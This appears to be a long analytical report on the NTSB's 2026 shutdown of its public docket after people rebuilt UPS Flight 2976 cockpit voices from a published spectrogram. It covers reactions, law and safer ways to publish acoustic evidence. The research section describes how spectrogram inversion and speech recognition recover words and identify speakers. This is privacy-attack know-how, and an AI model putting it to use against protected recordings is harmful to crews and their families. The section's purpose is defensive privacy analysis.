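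### A day for most files, longer for 42

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 May, 8 a.m. | The hearing begins and the UPS docket opens |
| 21 May, 3:07 p.m. | The NTSB announces that the docket system is "temporarily unavailable" |
| 22 May | The NTSB restores general access but holds back 42 investigations |
| 30 May | NPR reports that the UPS docket is open again and 41 dockets remain under review |
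| By 13 June | The NTSB opens new dockets on two rail accidents |
| 1 July | The NTSB adds the companies' submissions to the UPS docket |
| By 20 August | The NTSB publishes documents on a medical jet crash in Philadelphia |

On the first day, the agency could not say when the system would return, according to the travel news site Paddle Your Own Kanoo (2026). In its notice, the agency said only that it hoped to restore access as soon as possible.

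The figures of 42 and 41 are consistent if the UPS file, the one most people wanted to see, was among those held back on 22 May and was the only one the NTSB had released by 30 May. This is an inference, because the NTSB's spokesman, Peter Knudson, gave only the total. The agency may instead have cleared several files and added others.

Skores wrote that the NTSB had paused the release of "nearly all information related to its investigations", which is a little too broad. The notice mentioned only the docket system, and the NTSB publishes its final reports separately. Readers could presumably still look up the Board's conclusions about an old accident, but not the evidence behind them.

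### What the review looked for

The NTSB said in its notice that the review was meant to "examine the scope of the issue and evaluate solutions". A spokesperson told Skores that staff were making sure there was nothing else in the docket "that could compromise anybody's privacy". Taken literally, that covers more than spectrograms. It could include, for example, a detailed plot of a sound wave, which shows the air pressure at each moment and can be turned back into sound without the phase information that a spectrogram leaves out.

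The NTSB restored general access in about a day, so it almost certainly did not read every file. It had closed access to thousands of investigations. If there were 5,000 and each took ten minutes to check, one person would need more than 100 working days. The agency has about 400 employees, but most of them have other work. Staff more likely searched for document titles or types that suggested a sound study, set those investigations aside and reopened the rest.

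If so, the 42 files were possible problems, and some could turn out to be harmless. For example, a search for "sound spectrum" would find the spectrograms from American Airlines Flight 587, which stopped at 100 hertz and contain very little recoverable speech. A quick search could also have missed images in files with uninformative titles.

The NTSB has not disclosed which investigations it held back, whether they were all aviation cases, or what criteria a docket had to meet before the agency restored it. Most were probably aviation cases, since the problem arose from cockpit recorders, but the law also protects voice recordings from trains, ships and road vehicles.

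The NTSB has also not said whether the restored UPS docket includes the original spectrograms, altered versions or neither. It probably removed or changed them, since it would have had little reason to restore the same images while asking X and Reddit to remove audio made from them. Knudson did not address this in the statement to NPR. In the same story, Manley said the NTSB should never have published the images, which does not show whether they were still in the docket.

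The NTSB also does not appear to have updated the figure of 41 since the end of May, but it did resume publishing evidence. It announced new dockets on X for a freight train derailment in Glendora, Mississippi, and for an electrical fire on a train in Jersey City. Funk used the documents of 1 July to report on the dispute between UPS and Boeing. In August the agency released a large set of files on the Philadelphia crash. PhillyVoice's *3 findings from NTSB investigation into the Northeast Philly medical jet crash* (2026) summarised them. These releases show that the system was working again for new evidence in both aviation and rail, but they do not indicate the status of the older files under review.

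There is a reasonable argument for keeping the list of 41 private. Many of these files may have been online for years, and a list would tell anyone with saved copies which ones to try to re-create audio from. This is a much weaker reason to keep an entire docket closed. The NTSB could restore the maintenance records and interviews, withhold the sound study, and leave a note in its place, much as it marks cuts in a transcript.

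### Why the NTSB closed the whole system

The notice of 21 May referred to images "released as part of NTSB investigations, including" the UPS case. This wording does not make clear whether people had already rebuilt sound from other crashes or the NTSB only feared they would. Either way, removing only the UPS file would have left similar images online just as many people were learning that sound could be rebuilt from them.

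The announcement enlarged that audience. It had more than 333,000 views within about 14 hours, according to a copy of the thread in kotaKat (2026), *NTSB docket system offline after UPS 2976 CVR reconstructed from spectrogram*. The NTSB could hardly explain the problem publicly without drawing attention to the method, so it had a strong reason to close the other files first.

If Manley had warned the NTSB privately, it might have been able to withdraw the UPS study and search its other files while the docket system stayed open. Instead, it had about a day between his post and its announcement, and some people had already posted audio by then. Manley told NPR that his mistake had been "to idly speculate in public" about something with possible legal consequences, and that in hindsight he might have just notified the NTSB. People who find software flaws often warn the owner privately, so that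 the owner can fix the flaw before others hear of it.

Even so, it had narrower options:

| Option | What readers would have kept | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the UPS sound study | Everything else | Similar images stay online in other dockets |
| Close the UPS docket | All other investigations | The same, and readers also lose thousands of harmless pages |
| Block every document labelled as a sound study | Almost everything | Images in files with other labels stay online |
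| Close all aviation dockets | Rail, marine, highway and pipeline cases | Images of voices from trains or ships stay online |
| Close the whole system | Nothing in the docket system | Readers lose files that have nothing to do with sound |

Blocking by document type looks like the best of the narrower options, but it depends on consistent labels, and the docket system holds files that many investigators prepared over decades. A spectrogram might be in a sound study, but it might also be in a report on the cockpit recorder, a set of hearing slides or a company's submission, and someone would have to open those files to find it.

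Closing the whole docket for a single day seems defensible. The law forbids the NTSB to release any part of a cockpit recording, and an agency that suspects it is publishing forbidden material cannot comfortably leave it online while it checks. The NTSB could instead have blocked the labelled studies at once and searched the remaining files with the system open. Most readers would have kept their access, but some images would have stayed up for another day or more. A closure lasting weeks would have been much harder to defend.

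None of the NTSB's options would have retrieved the UPS image from people who had already downloaded it, so closing the docket could protect only files that nobody had copied yet.

### The cost to readers

Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Temporarily Pulls Public Docket System*, noted that the closure followed two days of testimony in the UPS case on maintenance reporting, earlier bearing findings and the design of the pylon. Reporters and lawyers who wanted to compare the testimony with the documents lost access to them the day after the hearing ended. According to the NTSB, Homendy had promised in her closing remarks on 20 May that the hearing transcript and all materials entered into the record would become part of the public docket.

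The closure probably affected Boeing, UPS and the other parties least, because they had taken part in the investigation and were due to receive the hearing transcript directly. It mainly hurt people outside the investigation, such as families who wanted to read the evidence themselves.

The public lost access to the 42 investigations for longer, and this affected some readers more than others. If the NTSB chose those investigations because they contained sound studies, researchers lost the cases they would need to learn how investigators use cockpit sound. A pilot reading about an engine failure in a small aircraft with no recorder would have lost access for about a day at most.

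People can still request a closed file under the Freedom of Information Act. But an agency normally has 20 working days to respond, and can take longer in unusual circumstances, whereas a docket page opens immediately. The NTSB could refuse to release a spectrogram if it considered the image part of a cockpit recording, but it would have a much weaker case for refusing the weather report from the same docket.

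The journalist Matthew Keys made the clearest public complaint, in a reply to the NTSB on X. According to kotaKat, he called the removal of a repository of public records "unprecedented" and an "inappropriate move by a government agency, regardless of the reason". NPR also called the response unprecedented, while Skores called it rare, and neither described an earlier closure of the whole system. Keys was right that the NTSB had withdrawn far more than it needed to. But "regardless of the reason" goes too far, because Congress has forbidden the Board to publish some of what it feared was in those files.

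Nobody appears to have reported a missed court deadline or a stalled research project. This is unsurprising, since most files were unavailable for about a day, and a researcher who found one old docket closed might not have complained publicly.

Under the NTSB's *Public docket* regulation, the agency "shall establish the public docket" after an accident and add material as it becomes available. Under *Records from accident investigations*, the head of the records division will make the docket available on the website once an investigation is complete. The second rule does not set a deadline or mention taking a docket down again.

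A short outage for repairs fits these rules easily, but it is harder to justify indefinitely closing the entire docket of a finished investigation, especially if only one document is in doubt. When the Board put its dockets online in 2009, it said it was complying with "legislative and executive mandates" on open government (AIN, 2009), so by its own account online access was more than a courtesy.

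### Should the NTSB have known?

"Nobody was aware that you can recreate audio from a picture," the NTSB's spokesperson told Skores. This probably means that nobody had raised the possibility when the agency published such images, since the spokesperson could not have known what every employee knew.

Even that is surprising for an agency with its own sound laboratory. Engineers usually learn to compute and reverse the short-time Fourier transform in the same course, and the standard method for estimating the missing phase was more than 40 years old. The agency was too careful to play a recording over the telephone, so someone there might have asked how else a pilot's voice could become public.

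Several people made the same point in reply to the NTSB's announcement. One, kotaKat, wrote that the agency did release cockpit audio, "just in a weird file format". Another recalled seeing an intern from the US Naval Research Laboratory decode a voice from a scanned waveform on a visitor's business card in about 1990. Nobody has confirmed the story, and a waveform is easier to turn back into sound than a spectrogram. But the story suggests that the general idea of recovering sound from a printed picture was not new to engineers.

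On the other side, many people outside the agency also seem to have missed the danger. The NTSB had published sound studies for decades without any known case of someone recovering voices from them. Its dockets had been online for almost 17 years, and their readers included pilots, manufacturers, lawyers and audio enthusiasts. The pilots' unions had fought hard for the ban on releasing cockpit sound and had every reason to object to a loophole, but there is no record that they warned the Board about these images.

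A specialist at the NTSB might also have known that software can reverse a spectrogram but assumed that a chart in a PDF, with its limited resolution and rounded colours, would not yield intelligible speech. Manley, an engineer, wrote only that people could "probably" reconstruct a lot of audio. Or the specialist might have assumed that nobody would go to the trouble, which was fairly safe to assume until coding assistants cut the work to minutes.

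The NTSB's division of work may explain the oversight better than ignorance does. The sound specialist was trying to identify a noise, while the directors looked for sensitive words in the transcript. An engineer could therefore understand the mathematics without thinking about publication, and an official responsible for publication could assume the chart was harmless.

The individual employees probably deserve the benefit of the doubt, but the agency deserves less of it. It had the technical knowledge and a legal duty to keep the recordings private, and a short test on one of its own images would have revealed the problem. The NTSB said in a budget request that the money would help it "advance expertise in emerging technologies", but it already employed people with most of the expertise it needed in this case. Knudson told NPR that the agency had "longstanding procedures" to protect cockpit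 recordings and was evaluating additional safeguards, but he did not say what those would be.

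## How pilots, investigators and the public judged the re-created voices

NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy was much angrier on X than her agency was in its notice. According to Claburn, she found it "deeply troubling" that emerging technology could "extract" cockpit audio from data the Board shares to explain accidents. She urged X, Reddit and other platforms to take down "such disgusting, manipulated posts".

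### The appeal to X and Reddit

Homendy was angry partly on behalf of the bereaved. When she opened the hearing two days before the docket closed, she told survivors and relatives that the official injury count left out the "invisible injuries" of people who saw the crash or lost someone in it. By the time she wrote her post, anyone following news of the crash on social media could come across the pilots' voices without looking for them.

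But "extract" and "manipulated" are hard to reconcile. Audio extracted from the Board's data would have come from the cockpit, while many readers would take "manipulated" to mean fake. Homendy may have meant only that people had processed the images with software, which is true. The word could also have helped her persuade moderators to act, since large platforms often restrict manipulated media that might deceive people.

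She could only ask, because the law on cockpit recordings applies to the Board, not to websites. Neither X nor Reddit appears to have answered publicly. Clips were still on X when The Register published Claburn's article at 00:20 UTC on 23 May, about 29 hours after the NTSB announced that its docket was offline. Nobody has published how many posts the platforms removed, so it is unclear whether her appeal had any effect.

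Some people expected the NTSB's removal request to backfire. In the comments on Slashdot's *NTSB Wants PDF Removed After It Exposed Final Cockpit Audio*, one person asked what "Barbara" would think, apparently meaning Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. Homendy's post probably sent some people looking for the clips. But the NTSB had already explained publicly why it was closing the docket, and saying nothing about the audio would not have kept people from hearing about it.

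### What pilots were promised

Ben Berman, a former NTSB investigator and airline pilot, said pilots had agreed to be recorded on the promise that the recordings would stay secret. On that view, the clips broke an agreement with every pilot who flies with a recorder.

An individual pilot cannot refuse the recorder and still fly for an airline, so "consent" here really means an agreement between regulators and the profession. The profession never got all it wanted. ALPA, the largest pilots' union, gave its account of the bargaining in *Cockpit Image Recorders Not Needed Or Wanted* (2004). When the government proposed cockpit voice recorders in 1963, ALPA asked for a rule limiting the recordings to accident investigation and keeping them from the public. The final rule stopped the FAA from using them to penalise pilots but did not stop airlines from using them for discipline. In 1990 the union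 wanted Congress to keep the recordings out of lawsuits entirely, but Congress let judges make exceptions.

By 2004, some pilots had contracts that limited an employer's use of cockpit recordings, but many did not. ALPA's legal manager, Jim Johnson, told an NTSB hearing that the 1990 law had prevented the news media from obtaining recordings of accidents in the United States for broadcast. In May 2026, people got around that protection by re-creating the cockpit audio of UPS Flight 2976 without obtaining the recording.

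Pilots have also had to resist pressure from employers and officials over the use of cockpit recordings, so strangers on the internet are not the only listeners they worry about. In 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people, after its crew chatted through much of the flight. Colgan then asked ALPA to study whether the airline could use cockpit recordings, according to FlightGlobal. Debbie Hersman, a member of the NTSB, suggested that pilots would break fewer rules if somebody was checking.

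Pilots' groups outside the United States have asked for wider protection. In *Protection of All Cockpit Recordings* (2023), the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) complained that most countries protect only recordings from equipment installed for investigators. It wanted the international rules to cover any audio or image recording made in a cockpit, "irrespective of how it is produced", including those from phones, tablets and portable cameras. Its proposed definition does not clearly cover sound that somebody rebuilds from a chart months later, though a pilot would have much the same reason to object.

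The federation also wants crews to keep a button that erases the voice recorder. IFALPA justified this partly by citing recordings that had reached the media, including those from the American Airlines crash near Cali and from Gol Flight 1907, a Brazilian airliner that crashed in 2006. This is better evidence for Berman's concern than the usual prediction that pilots will stop talking, because it shows a pilots' organisation citing past publication as a reason to keep control over the recorder. An erase button could deprive investigators of evidence after an incident that the pilots survive, though it would not have helped the crew of Flight 2976.

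### The union and the families

Neither the families of the three pilots nor the pilots' union, the Independent Pilots Association, which represents about 3,500 UPS pilots, appears to have commented publicly on the re-created audio. ALPA, which does not represent UPS pilots, also seems not to have commented, and its 2004 statement is not evidence of its view on the events of 2026.

The Independent Pilots Association's news page links to an interview from soon after the crash in which the union's president, Bob Travis, said the crew were highly trained and did everything they could to prevent the disaster. The page has nothing about the clips. The Louisville television station WDRB (2026) reported the docket's closure without quoting the union or any relatives.

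The union and the relatives have practical reasons to stay quiet, so their silence doesn't show what they think of the audio. The union is a party to the investigation, and parties agree to leave most publicity to the NTSB. Relatives may not want to draw more listeners to a clip by condemning it, and some are in the middle of lawsuits.

Sam Aguiar and Jonathan Hollan, lawyers for victims' families, had watched the hearing and issued a long statement on 22 May, the day after the docket closed. The press release, Law Firm Newswire's *Attorneys for Airline Crash Victims’ Families Frustrated With Boeing, UPS, ST Engineering* (2026), accused the companies of ignoring warnings about the bearing and described poor maintenance practices, but did not mention the re-created voices. The lawyers said their facts came from the public docket on the NTSB's website, though the agency had apparently not yet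 reopened the docket for this crash.

The families may also disagree among themselves. Relatives of the twelve people killed on the ground might want to know what happened in the cockpit, while the pilots' relatives would be hearing someone they knew. One person replying to the NTSB on X suggested letting victims' families hear the real recording if they agreed never to release it. That would keep the sound off the internet, but it would not settle whether one family should be able to hear another family's husband or father die.

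### A voice that may clear a crew

Manley is the only prominent person to have said publicly that the audio reflected well on the pilots. He told NPR that hearing them "made them seem more professional", because they sounded much calmer than he had imagined from the transcript. But he also said that, as a pilot, he understood why the NTSB withholds recordings of the last moments before a crash, and he thought the agency should not have published the images.

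Still, his remark suggests a reason to let people hear the voices. Readers of a transcript have to imagine the tone and may imagine panic, while hearing a calm voice could make them slower to blame the pilots. Blame was a concern for this crew. Some of the lawsuits named the captain's estate until October, and one person replied to the NTSB's post by asking whether it would study what might have happened if the crew had acted differently.

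It would be weak evidence on that question, though, because how calm a pilot sounds doesn't reliably show whether a decision was right. Whether anyone could have saved the aircraft depends on its speed, height and controls, which the flight data and the performance study can address.

John Cox, an airline captain and ALPA safety official, had worked on the investigation of USAir Flight 427, which crashed in 1994 after its rudder moved the wrong way. In 2004, when the NTSB was considering cockpit cameras, he warned that video of that crash, without more detailed flight data, might well have led investigators to the wrong answer and left a dangerous fault in the aircraft. Others thought video would have shown whether the pilot was pushing the rudder pedal or the pedal was moving by itself. ALPA had an interest in keeping cameras out, but Cox's point also applies to voices, because a listener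 who hears strain in a pilot's voice may decide that the pilot was at fault.

The Board also could not release only the recordings that flatter their crews, because a public that came to expect them would draw its own conclusions whenever the Board withheld one. The voices on the Delta tape that broadcasters played in 1989 embarrassed the crew, and listeners also heard screams. Another reply to the NTSB's post raised the same concern about pilots who do not stay calm, saying that people react in all sorts of ways when death is near and that the result should not become "shock content".

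This side of the argument seems stronger because investigators cannot make a family forget what it has heard, whereas they can issue a written correction if the public has misjudged a crew.

### The public's claim to the sound

Some of the people who replied to the NTSB wanted the recording. One wrote that the public deserved to hear it. Another asked why some recordings are released and others aren't. One reason is that many of the pilots' voices people remember from news coverage came from air traffic control radio. The FAA can release its tapes of those calls, and hobbyists with receivers record them too. The cockpit recorder also picks up what pilots say to each other off the radio.

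A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, found the clips "grisly" but opposed restrictions on what should be public information, and feared that a ban on posting dashboard or police body camera footage might come next. Another commenter replied that aviation safety depends on blameless reporting, which does not come naturally to people, and that nobody should change a successful system to satisfy an abstract principle. This commenter also thought the transcript already gives the public what it needs, and asked why the voices of identifiable people, often about to die, should be public at all.

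The comparison with body cameras is not very persuasive. Police officers use the power of the state against members of the public, who need a way to check what happened. The UPS pilots were private employees, and the public agency was the NTSB. The better argument for openness is therefore that people should be able to check the NTSB's work.

A commenter on Slashdot proposed rebuilding audio from old dockets and looking for places where it did not match the official transcript. Others replied that the Board mostly cuts swearing, and that a mismatch was very unlikely unless investigators were falsifying transcripts. The suspicion is not absurd, given what the Board left out of the Delta transcript.

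But re-created audio is poorly suited to this comparison. A sound study may cover only a short part of a recording, and the rebuilt speech is least reliable where the original words were hard to make out. A judge can make a much better comparison by listening to the original recording, but only in a case that reaches court.

A crash in Miami later that year shows how much the public can learn from text. On 6 September 2026 an Amazon cargo plane overran a runway, and the NTSB released a written summary of what the pilots had said well before any full transcript. WNYC's *A pilot of the Amazon cargo plane in Miami crash* (2026) reports that one of them had warned that they were coming in too fast. Without needing the audio, several experts said the crew should have abandoned the landing and circled around, and some questioned how well the pilots had worked together.

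### "Fabricated" and "approximation"

The NTSB wrote in its notice that people had been able to "reconstruct approximations" of cockpit audio, which implies an imperfect copy of a real source. News outlets used this description interchangeably with "fabricated", which implies that somebody made up the content.

The headline on Godlewski's article in FLYING used the word "fabricated", which the article contradicted. MiGFlug's *Spectrogram Leak Cracks Open the Black Box* (2026) said the NTSB had carefully framed the clips as fabrications, although the agency's notice did not use that word. Smits (2026) wrote in *AI Has Found a New Way Into Aviation Crash Investigations* that the audio was "not fabricated from scratch" and, in the next sentence, that the clips "falsely claim" to capture the crew's final exchanges.

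Other headlines made the opposite mistake, making the clips sound like the recording itself. Claburn's described the government as leaking the pilots' conversation, and Slashdot's described the PDF as exposing the final cockpit audio. "Approximation" is the most accurate of these terms, at least for audio that people made from the image. It should not be used for a clip of unknown origin, because anyone could have posted an invented conversation while the real reconstructions were circulating.

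Calling the audio "fabricated" might comfort a family at first, because a widow who believes a computer invented the voice may feel able to ignore it. But if she recognises her husband, she would have reason to doubt whatever else officials or reporters told her. MiGFlug suggested that the distinction might mean little to a grieving family. It still has a practical use, because a relative who knows the clip is approximate also knows that a harsh tone or a garbled word may have come from the software.

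In court, the label affects what a party would have to prove. Most of the lawsuits are in Kentucky, where the rules of evidence are close to the federal ones. A party that offers a recording must show that it is what the party says it is. A party could not honestly do that for an invented clip presented as cockpit audio, but for a reconstruction it could call an expert to explain how the software turned the image into sound. The other side could then challenge the missing phase information and the guessed colour scale.

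Even an honest reconstruction would face another objection, that a party normally has to produce the original recording or a faithful copy to prove what is on it. The original from Flight 2976 survived the crash, and a judge who needs to know what the pilots said can follow the federal procedure for hearing it in private. The clips could matter more outside the courtroom, where potential jurors may hear them without an expert to explain their faults.

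Commenters on Slashdot argued about the same distinction by comparing spectrograms to sheet music. One said that if a spectrogram counts as audio, then sharing sheet music is the same as playing a song. Another replied that sheet music rarely contains enough detail for a machine to reproduce the full performance. Sheet music is closer to the transcript than to a spectrogram, because it gives performers the notes and they supply the sound.

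### Actors, simulators and copied voices

People performed crash transcripts long before anyone rebuilt cockpit audio from an NTSB image. *Charlie Victor Romeo*, a play first staged in New York in 1999, has actors speak the words of crews in six real airline emergencies. Enthusiasts make simulator videos, and someone made one of Flight 2976 from the published transcript. The re-created voices bothered Berman more than staged dramatisations did.

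His preference looks odd if judged only on accuracy. An actor has to decide how frightened the captain sounds, usually without having heard the captain, and a good performance can make that guess stick in an audience's mind. A simulator video can show the wrong weather or a control movement that never happened. The re-created audio at least takes its timing and tone from the cockpit, which is also why someone worried about privacy would find it worse.

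| Form | Words | Timing and tone | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage play | From the transcript | Chosen by actors and director | The actors' |
| Simulator video | From the transcript | Partly from the transcript's times | A narrator's, or none |
| Cloned voice | From the transcript | Chosen by the software or its user | An imitation of the pilot's |
| Re-created audio | From the cockpit, including any words the Board cut | Roughly those of the cockpit | The pilot's, distorted |

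The makers of a play or a simulator video also work from words the Board has checked and chosen to publish. Their audience knows it is watching a performance and does not hear the dead crew's voices. A dramatisation can still hurt a family, especially if it makes a pilot look foolish, but it does not break the promise Berman described.

Voice cloning fits his distinction less neatly. A voice cloned from a pilot's old voicemail would contain no sound from the cockpit, and in that sense it would be a dramatisation like any other. But a relative might find it just as painful to hear as the real recording, and the NTSB could not prevent it even by removing every spectrogram from its docket.

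## What accident investigators can publish when images can become sound

The NTSB could prevent another leak like the one in May by no longer publishing pictures made from cockpit sound, but people outside the agency use the docket to check its work. Investigators have not identified the ringing on Flight 2976, for example. An engineer who has heard a failing bearing or a damaged fan make a similar noise might recognise it, but only if the NTSB publishes enough detail.

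### Why the type of file is a poor guide

Until May 2026, the Board in effect sorted this evidence by format, withholding audio and publishing charts in the docket. But the UPS spectrogram was a chart that contained speech, and some audio files contain nobody's voice, such as a recording of an alarm in an empty cockpit.

Banning more formats would not help much. If the Board banned spectrograms, an analyst could still publish the same magnitudes in a spreadsheet, and anyone could turn them back into sound more accurately than from a picture. A ban on all numbers computed from a recording would prevent this, but it would also cover harmless results such as engine speeds.

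A rule based on content would restrict a file according to what someone could recover from it. The sound of the pilots' voices and the remarks the Board cut from the published transcript still need protection, but the words in the transcript do not. Under such a rule, the Board would withhold a detailed spectrogram of speech in any format but could publish a chart of a pump's hum.

### The Challenger tape

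American judges have already had to consider whether the government can withhold a voice recording when the words are public. A recorder on the space shuttle Challenger taped the crew until the shuttle broke up on 28 January 1986, killing all seven. NASA recovered the tape from the ocean floor about six weeks later. It gave The New York Times a transcript but refused to release a copy of the tape, and the newspaper sued. The Times did not dispute the transcript's accuracy in court, but it wanted the inflections and background noises, which it thought might show whether the astronauts had any warning and whether the engines sounded unusual.

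NASA relied on the Freedom of Information Act's Exemption 6, which covers personnel files, medical files and "similar files" whose release would be a clearly unwarranted invasion of privacy. The trial court ruled in 1987 that the tape was not a similar file and ordered its release. In December 1990 the full appeals court reversed that ruling, six to five. Writing for the majority in *New York Times Company v. National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (1990), Judge Douglas Ginsburg said courts must look at the information requested, not the kind of file that holds it. He argued that a voice adds information to the words, just as hearing a Verdi opera is different from reading the libretto. He also noted that a written report and its accompanying picture may convey different things, so an agency might have to release one and not the other.

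The case then went back to the trial court, which had to weigh privacy against the public interest. In *New York Times Co. v. NASA*, Judge Norma Holloway Johnson (1991) ruled for NASA. The astronauts had talked only about technical matters, but she found that their families had a substantial privacy interest in "the very sound of the astronauts' words". If NASA released the tape, relatives could expect calls from reporters and might hear it whenever it was broadcast. She found almost no public interest in its release. The act is meant to show people what their government is doing, and in her view the crew's awareness of danger would reveal nothing about how NASA operated.

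Her reasoning about voices applies easily to Flight 2976. The NTSB had published a transcript, and the tone of a UPS pilot's voice reveals even less about the NTSB than an astronaut's revealed about NASA.

It applies less well to the ringing. NASA staff who had heard the Challenger tape swore that nothing was audible behind the voices except the booster rockets, so Johnson treated the newspaper's interest in background noise as speculation. The Flight 2976 recording does contain background noise, which the Board considered important enough to study and which reveals nothing personal about the crew. A court that weighed the voices and the ringing separately might protect the voices and favour releasing the ringing, unless it decided that section 1114(c) barred the release of both.

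A weakness of the 1991 decision is that outsiders had to accept NASA's description of a recording only NASA could play. In *Court Nibbles Away At FOIA*, the legal journalist Lyle Denniston complained that the more courts looked at the act, the more ways they found to let the government withhold information. His complaint is fair with regard to the background noise. If NASA could have separated that noise from the voices, releasing it would have let other people check NASA's description of it without exposing the families to the voices.

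### How much detail speech needs

To separate a noise from a voice in an image, investigators need to know how much detail makes speech recoverable. Some of the best recent evidence comes from research on office lighting. Motion sensors often turn off the lights when people sit still, so Myeongwon Chae and Seonghyuk Son studied sensors that detect typing, coughing and other sounds of people in a room. *From Sound to Occupancy* (November 2026) examines what an attacker could learn from the numbers such a sensor sends to a server.

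The most detailed version was a log-mel spectrogram. It groups frequencies into bands that get wider as the pitch rises, roughly as human hearing does, and shows each band's strength on a logarithmic scale. This one had 64 bands and 100 columns a second, or 6,400 numbers for each second of sound. A much coarser version kept only each band's average and spread over each second, or 128 numbers.

For the attack, Chae and Son trained a neural network to turn each version back into a spectrogram. They then ran 60 passes of Griffin-Lim and gave the resulting audio to a speech recogniser. They tested this on 200 recordings of people reading aloud and measured the share of words recovered in the right order:

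R = Σ LCS(w, ŵ) / Σ |w|

Here w is the list of words spoken in a recording, ŵ is the list the recogniser outputs, and |w| is the number of words spoken. LCS is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both lists in the same order. If someone says "the lights are off today" and the recogniser outputs "lights were off today", the series is "lights, off, today", and R is three-fifths, or 60%. The measure ignores extra words because recognisers tend to output long passages that nobody spoke when the sound is unclear.

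In a separate test, the attacker had to say which of 40 known people was speaking. Guessing would succeed 2.5% of the time.

| What the attacker gets | Numbers per second | Words recovered | Speaker identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mel spectrogram | 6,400 | 94.3% | 98.2% |
| Average and spread of each band, once a second | 128 | 0.8% | 97.8% |
| Outline of the loudness | 80 | 0.9% | 22.4% |
| Probabilities of 16 kinds of sound (version with least speaker leakage) | 16 | 0.1% | 37.5% |

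The detailed spectrogram yielded almost as many words as clean audio would, while none of the versions sent once a second yielded more than 1% of the words. But the per-second averages were still enough to identify the speaker nearly every time. Chae and Son think this is because a person's pitch range and the character of their voice change little during an utterance, so averaging preserves them but removes the fast changes that make up words.

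Identifying the speakers would by itself matter little for Flight 2976, because the public already knows who was flying. Pitch is a bigger concern. A frightened speaker's pitch often rises, and a chart with one column per second might show that rise even if nobody could recover a word. Johnson protected a similar kind of detail in 1991.

The test used clear speech recorded close to the microphone, so the percentages do not transfer directly to a cockpit. Noise would probably lower the 94% figure, though it did not make the voices in the UPS clips unintelligible. The 1% figure may understate the risk, since Chae and Son caution that their own decoder and recogniser failed but a better attacker might not. They did not test any rate between one and 100 columns a second, so their results do not show where in that range speech becomes recoverable.

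### Six ways to publish the ringing

The ringing is a convenient test case because it was strongest at about 6.35 kHz, above most of the energy in speech. The Board could have published evidence of it in at least six ways.

A written account of the ringing's timing, pitch and strength contains no trace of a voice, but readers have to trust the measurements. Investigators could also publish a table giving the frequency and strength of both tones ten times a second. The ringing lasted about 25 seconds if the two recorders stopped at the same moment, so the table would have about 1,000 numbers, compared with some 964,000 in the 30-second spectrogram used earlier as an example. An engineer could plot these numbers against the flight data, but couldn't use them to find a third tone that the analyst had missed.

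Investigators could publish only a narrow band of frequencies. A plot from 6.0 to 6.7 kHz would keep about 23 of the 257 rows in the earlier example. Readers could see the tone begin, drift and change in strength. Little speech would remain except the hiss of "s" and similar consonants. Combined with the transcript, that hiss might reveal exactly when some words were spoken, but not much about how a pilot sounded.

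The lower tone, at about 2.1 kHz, is riskier to publish because it lies among the overtones that distinguish vowels. A strip from 2.0 to 2.2 kHz would be only six or seven rows high, but it would brighten and fade as the crew spoke. It might not reveal many words, but the Board would need to test that before publishing the strip.

The analyst would also have to discard the other frequencies before drawing the plot, because cropping a picture in a PDF often only hides the unwanted part, and a reader can uncover it.

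Most existing privacy filters remove the wrong frequencies for this case. *FeatureSense* (Chhaglani, Gomasta and colleagues, 2025) describes one system that removes everything from 300 to 8,000 hertz, which would delete both tones along with the speech. Several others keep only low frequencies. The NTSB would need a filter that keeps a high band, and there seems to be much less research on how well that keeps speech private.

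**Cutting out the speech.** The transcript group already notes when each remark begins, so an analyst could blank those parts of the image. The blanks would need a margin at each end, because each window overlaps its neighbours and includes some of their sound. This would work well for a noise during a quiet cruise. In the last seconds of an emergency, the crew and the alarms may leave few pauses, and the blanks would fall where readers most want to compare the noise with what the pilots were doing. For the ringing, the analyst could blank only the lower part of the plot during speech, which would leave the 6.35 kHz line unbroken but put gaps in the 2.1 kHz line.

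**Coarsening the time.** With one column a second, the whole ringing would take up about 25 columns. A steady tone survives this treatment, and investigators can even measure its pitch more precisely. A window of T seconds separates frequencies that are about 1/T hertz apart:

Δf = 1 / T

The frequency resolution is 31.25 hertz for a 32-millisecond window and 1 hertz for a one-second window. If the tones hold steady for the whole second, the longer window could help show whether the upper tone's frequency was exactly three times the lower one's, which would suggest a common source.

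The drawback is less precise timing. Readers could still tell from a start time accurate to the nearest second that the ringing began several seconds before the left engine's readings became unreliable, but they could not match a brief change in the tone with a thump or a click.

Long windows alone do not protect speech. If the analyst used one-second windows but started a new one every 8 milliseconds, the overlap would again let software estimate the phases. The image would also need fewer columns. Even then, a single one-second column can hold about 8,000 frequencies at the sampling rate in the earlier example. Chae and Son got their low figure with 128 numbers a second or fewer, so it may not hold for a picture with thousands. The safer version would have one column a second and show only narrow bands around the two tones.

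**Publishing only the comparison recordings.** The test recordings from the other UPS MD-11 don't contain anyone's last words. If the people on board kept quiet or agreed to publication, releasing the spectrograms, or even the audio, would raise few privacy concerns. Readers could check whether any fan, pump or alarm came close to 6.35 kHz. But the investigators found no match, so these recordings mainly rule out possible sources of the ringing.

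The Board could fill part of that gap with a synthetic tone. An analyst would generate it from the measured frequencies and strengths, using no audio from the accident. Mechanics and pilots could hear roughly what the investigators heard. The tone would be cleaner than the real noise, though, and would lack any feature the analyst had not measured.

**Giving a few people supervised access.** Specialists from the parties already hear recordings in the NTSB's secure room. The Board could invite independent acoustics experts to study the full spectrogram there, under the same nondisclosure agreement the specialists sign. Section 1114(c) forbids only public disclosure, so access for a few named people looks lawful, though no court seems to have considered it. The experts would see all the detail, which would be useful when nobody can identify a noise. But the Board would choose the experts, and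 an expert who disagreed with its findings could not publish the evidence.

For the ringing, the Board's best choice is probably to publish the table of measurements, the strip around 6.35 kHz and the comparison recordings, and to let outside experts examine the rest under supervision. That would not work for a noise like a thump, which spreads across many frequencies in a fraction of a second, so neither a narrow band nor a coarse time scale would preserve it. If a pilot was speaking at the same moment, the Board might be able to publish little more than a written description of the noise.

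### Testing a file before release

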